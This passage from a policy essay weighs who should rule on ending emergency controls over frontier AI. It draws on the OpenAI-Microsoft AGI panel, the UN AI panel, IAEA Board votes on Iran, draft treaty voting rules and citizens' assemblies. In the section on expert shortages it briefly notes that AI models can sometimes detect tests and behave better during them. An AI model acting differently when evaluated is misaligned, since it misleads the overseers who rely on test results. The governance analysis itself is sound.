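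In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April they amended the contract so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the panel was gone and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI at all. The panel had existed on paper for six months, and there is no public sign that the companies ever appointed anyone to it or that it met.

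The reason seems to have been commercial and to have had little to do with the panel. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft worried that this would break its contract with OpenAI. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worked out the new terms themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. They replaced an uncertain verdict with fixed dates, which suited them both.

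Two companies are entitled to rewrite their own contract, and fixed dates probably improved this one. Emergency controls are different because they bind people who never signed the agreement. If the fifteen governments in the invented case could abolish the ruling body by amending their founding agreement, they might do so as part of a bargain over something else, such as access to the project's models. The companies under the ban would have no say in the decision to abolish it. Forethought's draft treaty, which would also have an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived, would need protection against this.

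One way to protect the ruling body is for the founding agreement to end the project's exemption if the body ceases to exist or has too few members to sit. The founders should also appoint the members at the outset. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently planned to assemble their panel only once there was a declaration to verify, so the panel had no members to object when the companies dropped it.

Founders could also give an outsider a say over any change. OpenAI's safety committee has a little of this protection. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to attend all board meetings of the company's for-profit arm and to see what the board learns about AI safety decisions. OpenAI granted these rights in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general (Fortune, 2025), so it presumably could not withdraw them without a dispute with a public official. The committee is hardly independent,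 since its other three members sit on OpenAI's board.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has chosen AI experts far more openly. In August 2025 its General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to TRT World. The panel writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and has no power over governments or companies. Under a draft of its terms (United Nations, 2025), the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a closed list of forty people. He would look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, and give due consideration to governments' nominees.

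The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The people he recommended include Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The forty serve for three years in a personal capacity, although some come from companies and governments, as Minkara notes on the site of the UN's information centre in Washington.

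The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations meeting record *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

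The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Finke expects governments to make this complaint about expert councils with real power, but the United States made it about a panel that only writes reports. A disaster might soften the American position. Without one, it is hard to imagine the United States accepting a UN panel that could end an American project's monopoly.

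Ukraine supported the panel but not the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person helped manage a leading Russian state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Because the list was closed, governments could only accept or reject all forty people together. A closed list prevents governments from removing experts whose views they dislike, but it also protects a member with a real conflict. A separate ethics committee could examine such complaints before the vote.

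At the same meeting, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. In July 2026, after the panel's first report, five researchers at Umeå University were still asking for these procedures in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complained that the panel's report named its donors but included no declarations of members' interests, and they could not tell whether governments had any control over its contents. The panel's secretariat sits inside the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims and had also helped review the candidates.

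Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They do not oppose such a panel either, since Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that had recommended it. Their most useful criticism for anyone designing a ruling body is that the report relies heavily on AI developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Forty independent people who saw only the project's test results could easily repeat the project's conclusions.

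They also criticise the report for presenting a broad consensus and adding only that "no member endorses every point". This is a fairly mild fault in a scientific report, but it would be serious in a ruling on whether to end emergency control, because governments and companies would need to know how many members thought the danger had passed and why the rest disagreed.

Governments influence the IPCC much more directly. They approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider its most serious independence problem. The practice has a benefit, since a government that has approved a sentence about climate change cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. But a ruling body could not work this way, because if the fifteen governments had to approve each line of its findings, any of them could hold up a finding that the danger had passed. Governments could still approve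 the method in advance, including the experts' tests and the level of risk that would count as too high, without having a say over the findings.

### The shortage of independent experts

All this assumes that founders can find enough qualified people with no stake in the result. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a government project may have absorbed many or even most employees of the AI companies. For her board she suggests drawing on research organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and on the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR to evaluate their models, as she mentions, and if the United States were the holder, the government centre would belong to it. The pool of candidates is already small, and security clearance narrows it further.

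It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites surveys in which machine learning researchers in general estimated the risk as lower than people who work on AI safety did, and academics expected AGI later than researchers at AI companies did. Most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew them tended to see more danger. She therefore wants board members who specifically understand catastrophic risks from AI, and warns against treating a general publication record as a qualification.

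This is reasonable for a board that supervises a dangerous project, but it could bias a ruling on the ban. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps worried people are more likely to study them. Either way, a panel chosen by her test would lean towards continuing the ban, and a panel chosen by publication record would lean towards ending it. Founders could decide the outcome through the job description, even if they appointed none of their friends. Reserving some seats for each group would make this harder.

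Disclosure is the mildest remedy for conflicts of interest, and practice varies. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. A standing committee at the IPCC reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel have full public declarations and a committee with rules on *recusal*, the withdrawal of a member from a decision in which they have a conflict. Recusal works well if the conflict concerns one case among many. An adviser with shares in a drug company can withdraw when that company's drug comes up. But a ruling on the ban affects every AI company, so a member of the ruling body who held AI shares would have to withdraw from the body's main case.

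It would be cleaner to make members sell their shares in AI companies and chip makers before they take office. Some researchers hold private-company shares that they cannot easily sell, so the founders might have to arrange a buyer. The price should be fixed in advance, or the member would still profit from a ruling that raised it.

Future jobs are harder to deal with than shares. While the ban lasts, the project is the only employer for researchers who want to work on frontier models, so they have a reason not to annoy its directors. A cooling-off rule could bar members from working for the project or any AI company for, say, three years after they leave office, and compensate them for it. A similar gap before they join would weaken old loyalties. But AI changes so fast that someone three years out of a company may never have used the methods in dispute, so the gap before office should probably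 be much shorter than the gap after.

None of these rules covers a researcher's convictions. Someone who has spent ten years warning that AI will kill everyone, or insisting that it won't, has a reputation to defend and can't give it up before taking office. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN report's priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, but did not doubt those members' integrity.

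People from other safety-critical fields have less to defend because their careers are not in AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests specialists in testing defence technology for her board, and risk managers from other dangerous industries for the project's audit team. An engineer who has spent years reading safety cases for reactors or aircraft can notice a missing test or an unchecked assumption, but she may not know that an AI model can sometimes detect a test and behave better during it. AI researchers with opposing views could explain such problems to her without having a vote. The panel would also need AI specialists on its own staff, because it would gain little independence if only the project's scientists could explain the project's results.

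## Boards of states and the example of the IAEA

One reason to make the ruling body a board of states is that governments have a better claim than experts to decide how much risk their countries should accept. Another is that a ruling would be hard to enforce without their courts, police and armies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons, has had such a board since 1957. Its governors regularly receive technical reports on dangers they cannot see for themselves, argue about what the findings mean, and vote, which is close to what the ruling body would have to do.

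### How the Board works

About 180 states belong to the Agency. They meet once a year in a General Conference, and a Board of 35 members makes most of the decisions in between. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the outgoing Board designates the ten countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The Statute also divides the world into eight regions, and if none of the ten is in a region, the Board designates the most advanced country there as well. Designated members fill 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22, nearly all by region, with five for Latin America, four each for Africa and Western Europe, and fewer for the rest. Designated members serve for one year, and the Board can designate them again immediately. Elected members serve for two years, and those in regional seats cannot be re-elected immediately.

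Each governor has one vote and nobody has a veto. The budget needs two thirds of those present and voting, and almost everything else needs a simple majority. "Present and voting" usually excludes governors who abstain. At least two thirds of the Board, or 24 governors, must take part, so 13 votes could in principle carry a simple-majority decision, or fewer if some governors abstained.

The inspectors are part of the Agency's staff, the Secretariat, which is led by a Director General. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval. He answers to the Board as a whole, but neither he nor his staff may take instructions from any single government. The Secretariat reports the facts to the Board, which judges them.

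The Board's June resolution on Iran, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), illustrates the division. The Director General had concluded from samples and records that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites, and that his inspectors could not tell what had become of the material. The Board then made the legal and political judgment that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which it accepts inspections. That finding obliges the Board to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

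The same resolution sets out how the case could end. If Iran provided the missing information and access, and the inspectors verified it, the Secretariat could report that the issues were no longer outstanding, and the Board would not need to consider them further. The founders of a body that rules on emergency control of AI could adopt a similar procedure. If its technical staff reported that the danger had passed, governments that wanted to keep the controls would have to explain why.

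### Who gets a seat

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) shows from the Agency's archives that governments have argued about the Board's membership since before the Agency existed. In 1956 an Indian delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a new "colonial situation". In 1961 the Soviet Union complained that the West had an "automatic voting majority", and wanted the seats split equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Since 2015 Iran has objected to the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technically advanced states. Iran is not a neutral critic, but it has a point. The five leading countries designated in 1957 were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. All five, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place, were on the Board when it voted on Iran in June 2025.

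Informal promises about seats were not kept. According to South Africa's delegate, the negotiators had privately agreed that Africa and the Middle East would get two elected seats, but the first General Conference gave them one. The 1961 conference approved a larger Board to correct this, but then elected no African country. The Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend its meetings without a vote, which some members called second-class membership.

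The founders' choices have also been very hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved an enlargement from 35 seats to 43, according to IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, but two thirds of all member states must accept it before it takes effect. By 2025 only 68 had done so, and the number required had grown to 120 because more states had joined. Mayhew puts the pace at fewer than two acceptances a year. The enlargement also needs a list assigning every country to a region, approved by 90% of those voting, and no official list exists. Twelve countries still belong to no regional group and cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan spent about thirty years trying to join one.

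An AI board on this pattern would reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI. In the hypothetical case, that would guarantee seats to the governments behind the project. The ban would protect their seats, because it would stop other countries from catching up.

### The rulings on Iran

In September 2005, more than two years after inspectors reported secret nuclear work, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. The Board usually decides by consensus, so holding a vote was a sign of disagreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. Britain, France and Germany, with American support, first wanted to send the case to the Security Council immediately, but that was too controversial, so they left the timing open. They also dropped a deadline for the Director General's next report because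 some governors might have refused to vote for a text that included one.

Only Venezuela voted against the resolution, but other members abstained. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) called the resolution the work of "a Group of Members" and said the split showed that there was no international consensus. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply. Russia and China could have vetoed each of the Council's resolutions but did not.

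On 15 December 2015 the Board came as close as it ever has to ruling that an emergency was over. Without a vote, it closed its file on whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. Earlier that month the Director General had reported that Iran ran a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and that he had no credible signs of such work after 2009. The IAEA's list of resolutions puts the decision under the name of that year's nuclear deal with Iran, which suggests that the governors wanted the matter settled because of the deal.

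The Board closed the file too early. Inspectors later found uranium traces at undeclared sites. By 2025 the Agency had concluded that Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from its old programme at one of them, Turquzabad, from 2009 until 2018, so it was there when the Board closed the file. The governors may still have made a defensible choice if they thought an agreement about the future was worth more than a full account of the past. But they were making a judgement about diplomacy, and nobody voted against it, so unanimity among governments is weak evidence that a danger has passed.

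On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the motion, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso opposed it (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). Iran immediately said it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The timing does not prove that the vote caused the attack, but the finding was followed by war rather than better inspections.

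Since then the Agency has known less about Iran than it did before the vote. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and they cannot verify its stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran cancelled an arrangement to resume inspections at those sites after another divided vote in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

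The Board reported Iran to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, and needed a separate resolution to do so, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China then voted against even holding a Security Council meeting about Iran. They lost 11 to 2 and could not block the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, according to the Iranian outlet Tabnak's *مخالفت روسیه و چین با برگزاری نشست شورای امنیت علیه ایران* (2026). Permanent members can veto sanctions, however, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes any action by the Council as unlikely.

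Two more votes complete the series. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) reports the June 2024 vote, and Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) gives the count for June 2026.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance | 22 | 1 (Venezuela) | 12 |
| December 2015 | File on past weapons work closed | no vote | – | – |
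| June 2024 | Iran censured for not cooperating | 20 | 2 (China, Russia) | 12 |
| June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 (Burkina Faso, China, Russia) | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must comply fully with inspections | 19 | 3 (China, Niger, Russia) | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran must declare its enriched uranium | 21 | 3 (China, Niger, Russia) | 10 |
| September 2026 | Iran reported to the Security Council | 23 | 3 (China, Niger, Russia) | 8 |

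### Evidence or alliance

Western allies on the IAEA's board voted together on Iran in 2005 and 2025. The roll call attached to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) shows 22 countries in favour. Twelve were members of NATO, and three more (Australia, Japan and South Korea) had defence treaties with the United States. No NATO member abstained. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the 19 countries that voted in favour in June 2025. Ten belonged to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea again voted with them.

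This doesn't show that they ignored the evidence, since allies may read the same report and honestly agree about it. Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore also voted for the 2005 finding. Of the Board's members in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries that had usually sympathised with Iran, only Venezuela voted against it. Many governments abstained, and some of them may have accepted the inspectors' facts but disliked what Western countries wanted to do with them.

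The votes of Russia and China are more revealing because they changed. Both countries abstained in 2005 and have opposed every resolution in the table since 2024. The inspectors' case had not weakened in the meantime. By 2025 they had reported undeclared sites, cleaned-up locations and explanations from Iran that were not technically credible. The bombing of Iran cannot explain the change either, since Russia and China were already voting against in June 2024. They had other grievances, including the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal, but those concern who is to blame for the crisis, not whether Iran cooperated with inspectors. Their relations with the West had also worsened considerably.

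Neither camp behaves much like a panel of judges. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the charge against Iran, gathered support for it and voted on it, which is close to what Chief Justice Coke objected to in Bonham's Case. By September 2026 the United States had also bombed the sites in question. On the other side, China, Russia and Venezuela, all Board members at the time, joined Iran in a statement about its case the day before the June 2025 vote (IAEA, *Joint Statement by several Member States on Agenda Item 6(f)*, 2025). In 2026 Iran, China and Russia told the Board that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats against Iran had ended, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, a report by Al-Manar, the television channel of Iran's ally Hezbollah.

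The Secretariat's separate role limits the harm when governors vote by alliance, because they have to vote with a report in front of them that they did not write. It does less to protect the inspectors from the governors' reputation. After the September 2026 vote, Iran's ambassador said the vote had ruined confidence in the Agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility", without distinguishing the staff from the Board.

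The Iran votes also show that a result can depend on how abstentions are counted. If the Board had needed two thirds of all 35 governors, or 24 votes, all six votes in the table would have failed, even the one with 23 in favour. If it had needed two thirds of those voting yes or no, all six would have passed easily, since the closest was 19 to 3. Many governments would probably also abstain on a ruling about AI, to avoid offending either the holder or the countries under the ban. If a ruling to end the controls needed a share of all members, each abstention would help keep them in place.

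In the Iran votes, the governors judged a country with no seat on the Board and much less power than several of its members. Those votes provide little evidence about whether the governors would order the United States or China to give up something valuable, a question an AI board would face in its first case.

### Six votes out of fifteen

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, has an early version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The treaty's design is close to the IAEA's. Under Article III, all parties would meet in a conference at least once a year, and a fifteen-member Executive Council would oversee a technical secretariat. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat, and the conference would elect ten other countries to two-year terms, five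 each year.

The permanent members would have no veto. When the secretariat proposed a change to the limits on AI training, the Executive Council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus. If it failed, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Ten members, two thirds of the Council, would have to be present. If only ten attended, six could loosen the limit on training for the whole world if all ten voted, and four could do so if three abstained.

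The ten elected members are enough for a quorum, so six middle-sized countries could raise the limit with no permanent member present. In practice, the five permanent members would be unlikely to miss such a meeting. If all fifteen members voted, a change would need eight votes, so the five would need three others to pass or block it. Any six members could also stop a decision by staying away, because the remaining nine would be too few for a quorum.

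A simple majority makes sense for tightening the limit, when delay may be dangerous. The draft applies the same rule to loosening the limit, which is harder to reverse. A vote to loosen should need at least a majority of all fifteen members, not just of those present. The IAEA's board met that standard in every vote on Iran, with at least 19 of its 35 governors in favor, but the IAEA Statute did not require it.

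### Two governments, each with a veto

In the institute's later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, acting by consensus. Scher and colleagues' reasons are that voting power should reflect geopolitical realities and that an agreement is easier to adapt if few parties have to approve a change. Other states with a great deal of power or specific leverage over AI could join later. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council might also keep only those two members permanently.

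The technical body would update the computing limits, and either government could veto its decisions. This is slightly better than the reverse veto on Iraq, because the experts could raise a limit on their own initiative, and a government would have to object to stop them. Lifting the basic prohibition on superintelligence, however, would take an amendment, so one government could keep the ban in place indefinitely by doing nothing.

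A council of two could also make the opposite error and lift the restrictions too early. Washington and Beijing might do this together if both grew tired of the restrictions, or if each privately believed that it would win a race. Every other country would share the danger, but their objections would have no legal effect. The two governments check each other against cheating, but both might have an interest in declaring superintelligence safe for everyone else.

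### The arithmetic of Forethought's votes

In Forethought's draft for a joint AI project, countries would vote by shares, as in a company. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that stay out of frontier training and do not attack members. The remaining 23% would be for sale to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

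Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or amend the treaty, would need two thirds. The other shareholders would have 48% between them, so no major decision could pass without American consent. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds, almost exactly the combined share of the other founders.

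This changes if many of the shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. It would reach exactly two thirds once 22 percentage points of the equity had no vote. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether to count non-voting shares. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, because Forethought limits the governing board to countries with more than 1% of the investment in the project, and these shares are a gift.

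| Shares that carry votes | American share of the vote |
|---|---|
| All | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% |
| Neither the 10% nor the 23% | 77.6% |

Forethought's proposal guards against this by requiring major decisions to have the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, so the United States would need the support of five others. But this condition appears only in the description of the proposal. The draft treaty text in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight in a work-in-progress note, but if governments signed that text and companies bought the shares for sale, the United States might be able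 to rewrite the treaty by itself.

Even with the safeguard, the United States would have a very strong position on ending emergency control. The founders' condition lets allies restrain it from doing something new, but gives them no way to make it stop something it is already doing. The project could change the limit on computing power above which other developers need its permission. That isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could decide alone whether to raise or keep the limit. The choice of the expert committee that would determine when AGI had arrived, and so when the interim arrangement must end, isn't on the list either. Ending the project's monopoly would presumably require an amendment, which the United States could block.

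### The defence of boards that powerful states control

Forethought doesn't claim that this distribution is fair, and calls its small group of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It argues that the United States would refuse a much weaker position, and that a board on which the United States sometimes needs allies is better than the likely alternative, American control with no partners.

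A majority of the IAEA's Board could make a finding against Iran over the objections of great powers, but it could not enforce one. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council twice. The first report led to years of sanctions because Russia and China let them pass. The second will probably lead to nothing because they object. If an AI board of middle-sized countries ordered the United States to open its project, the order might not even slow the project down.

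A ruling to end controls is in one respect easier to carry out than sanctions, which require many governments to act and can be blocked by a veto. Once controls end, other countries and companies can resume training unless the holder acts to prevent them. In the invented case, the coalition would have to seize chips or threaten companies without its former legal authority, and some of its fifteen members might refuse. The ruling would be much weaker against the project itself, which could continue inside its own secured sites.

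Physical control may matter more than votes. Forethought proposes putting half the project's computing power outside the United States and equipping all its data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country can access. It would also divide the encrypted model among the founders, so that nobody could use it without the consent of two thirds of them. If these devices worked, six of the nine founders could keep the model from the other three, even if one of those were the United States, regardless of how many shares each country held. But the devices would have to withstand a project that might by then have the best hackers in the world, human or AI.

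The other argument for such boards is that rivals watch each other. Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to demand checks and balances, because each member fears being overpowered by the rest. That fear could plausibly limit abuses within the coalition, but it gives less assurance that the controls will end, because all the members share in the monopoly and can settle disputes by redividing the profits.

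Board members from outside the coalition would not be neutral either. The countries under the ban lose money and influence for as long as it lasts, so their members would be tempted to find that the danger had passed. A board could take half its members from these countries and half from the coalition, and require some votes from both sides. A ruling that passed would be credible, since at least one member must have voted against their own government's interest. But either side could prevent a ruling by voting as a bloc, and the default rule would then decide the case.

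## Citizens' assemblies and referendums

Even if a board divides its seats between the coalition and the countries under the ban, its members still answer to governments. Most citizens answer to nobody in the dispute, and they would have to live with the results if emergency control were wrongly ended or wrongly continued. They could take part in the decision through a referendum of the whole electorate or through a *citizens' assembly*, in which ordinary people chosen by lot to match the population hear evidence, discuss it and vote.

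### How the draw works

In practice, organisers draw lots twice, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains. They first invite a large random sample of the population, usually by post. Those who accept form a pool, and an algorithm draws the assembly from it at random, within quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. The members then typically meet over several weekends to hear witnesses, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

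The quotas exist because volunteers are not typical of the population. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer and 600 of them have a degree, in a country where only 30% of adults do. An assembly of 100 that matches the country needs 30 graduates and 70 others, so each graduate in the pool has a 5% chance of a seat and everyone else has a 17.5% chance. Correcting a skewed pool makes equal chances impossible, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), and very unequal chances give people a reason to manipulate the draw. In this example, a graduate could more than triple her chance by hiding her degree. Algorithms can limit the problem but not remove it. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) compares a method that raises the lowest chances with one that holds down the highest, and finds that the second often leaves many volunteers with no chance of a seat.

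Choosing members by lot makes it very hard to capture them beforehand. A government can appoint a friendly ambassador or scientist, but it cannot bribe or threaten assembly members before the draw, because nobody knows who they will be. Even if 40% of the population depended on the project for their living, these people would form a majority of a random 100-member assembly less than 2% of the time.

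The invitations are easier to distort. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) cites research showing that postal lists under-represent rural areas and Hispanic and non-English-speaking households. Most people who are invited decline, and some groups decline more often than others. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept, but the method can only use measured characteristics. If people who fear AI are twice as willing to take part, an assembly with a representative mix of ages and education levels could still lean towards continuing the ban. Organisers can ask volunteers for their opinions and balance those too, although volunteers might lie to improve their chances of selection.

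### Ireland and France

Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 is the best-known success. It had 99 members and a chair appointed by the government, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. Parliament gave it several topics. The first was the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, which it discussed over five weekends. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted said the ban should not stay in the constitution unchanged, and 64% said the law should allow abortion for any reason, most of them within a time limit. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the ban, on a turnout of 64%.

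National Observer (2021) says citizens' assemblies played a key role in Ireland's decision on abortion. The assembly showed politicians that a change they had long considered too dangerous could win public support. But abortion was a moral question that most people already understood, and the evidence was public. Irish politicians also wanted help with a decision they found awkward, whereas the holder of emergency control may not want help deciding to give it up.

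France's Citizens' Convention on Climate was much less successful. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people discussed how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. The members produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and his government weakened many others before they became law. The two chambers of parliament could not agree on wording for a climate clause in the constitution, so the referendum on it never took place. When the members reconvened to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

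Macron could defend some of this, because an elected government has to fit proposals into a budget and existing law, and the 150 unelected members had no mandate to bind it. But he had made the promise and then judged for himself whether he had kept it. The Irish question was also simpler, and voters settled it in a referendum whose result ministers could not change. A ruling on emergency control could have the same advantage if the assembly had to answer yes or no and the law fixed the consequences in advance. If the assembly instead proposed a long list of ways to relax the ban, the coalition could adopt only the minor ones and still claim to have listened.

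### A draw for the whole world

In 2021 a group of civil society organisations held the first citizens' assembly for the whole world, on the climate and ecological crisis. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, using interviews, surveys and observation. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluators were not complete outsiders. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population, and the organisers streamed the draw and published the code. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States.

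A local organisation near each point, called a community host, recruited four to six candidates, which produced a pool of 675. A second draw took one person from each point so that the assembly would match the world's population by sex, age, education and opinion on climate change, and the result came very close to those targets. The 100 members met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks, and 98 stayed to the end, according to the Global Assembly's guide for facilitators.

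Recruitment by the hosts was the weakest step. They were supposed to find people at least two degrees of separation away from them, but some members turned out to be their hosts' friends or colleagues. The hosts had understandable reasons, since pandemic rules prevented door-to-door visits in many places and one host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Hosts under authoritarian governments struggled to approach random people about a political event. For a ruling on AI controls, a government could exploit this step by supplying its own host, who would handpick a citizen even though the point on the map was chosen at random.

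The organisers and their experts also had a lot of influence after the draw. A committee of experts advised on the question, the witnesses and the reading material. The witnesses recorded their testimony in advance, so members had little chance to challenge them. Curato and colleagues found that members saw the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. Before the assembly, about a third of members had said they did not think climate change was a global crisis, and another 8% did not know, yet the evaluators found no climate denial in the deliberations they studied. They found no deep criticism of capitalism either, perhaps because the expert committee had favoured measures that were possible within five years.

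The evidence may have convinced the sceptics, but they may also have felt that nobody had invited them to disagree. If a third of an AI assembly arrived believing that the danger had passed and none of them said so, a vote to continue the ban would be hard to interpret. The project and the companies under the ban should each be able to call witnesses, and members should be able to question every witness live and ask for others. The founders should fix the wording of the question before the emergency, because an assembly would probably answer differently if asked whether to "risk another disaster" than if asked whether to "end the project's monopoly".

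The draw also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change. In an assembly with only 100 seats, a small country that lost thousands of people in an AI disaster might have no member. The Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* says its organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future. That would make such gaps less likely, but it would also make serious discussion much harder to organise.

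### Assemblies on AI

Citizens have begun to deliberate about AI, though on much easier questions than when emergency control should end. In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, the centre reports, and the assembly had 40 members. They made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The centre also surveyed 734 residents beforehand, so it could compare the public's first impressions with the views of a small group that had studied the subject.

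An Irish parliamentary committee has twice asked for a citizens' assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Participants at a meeting in Edinburgh in March 2026 wanted the British government to set up a permanent one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. These participants were stakeholders, not people chosen by lot. A permanent assembly would exist before any emergency, so the holder of emergency control could not design it. Its members would need to change often, or companies and governments would have years to get to know them.

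### The Swiss votes on emergency powers

Switzerland has come closest to letting the public decide when emergency powers end. On 30 August 1939 its parliament gave the Federal Council, the seven-member government, unlimited power to make law (Kley 2015, *Mit Macht durch den Krieg*). Parliament followed its own precedent from the First World War, when the government kept its emergency powers until late 1921, according to Schneider. Citizens could normally force a referendum on a new law, but not on these government decrees or on any decree that parliament declared urgent.

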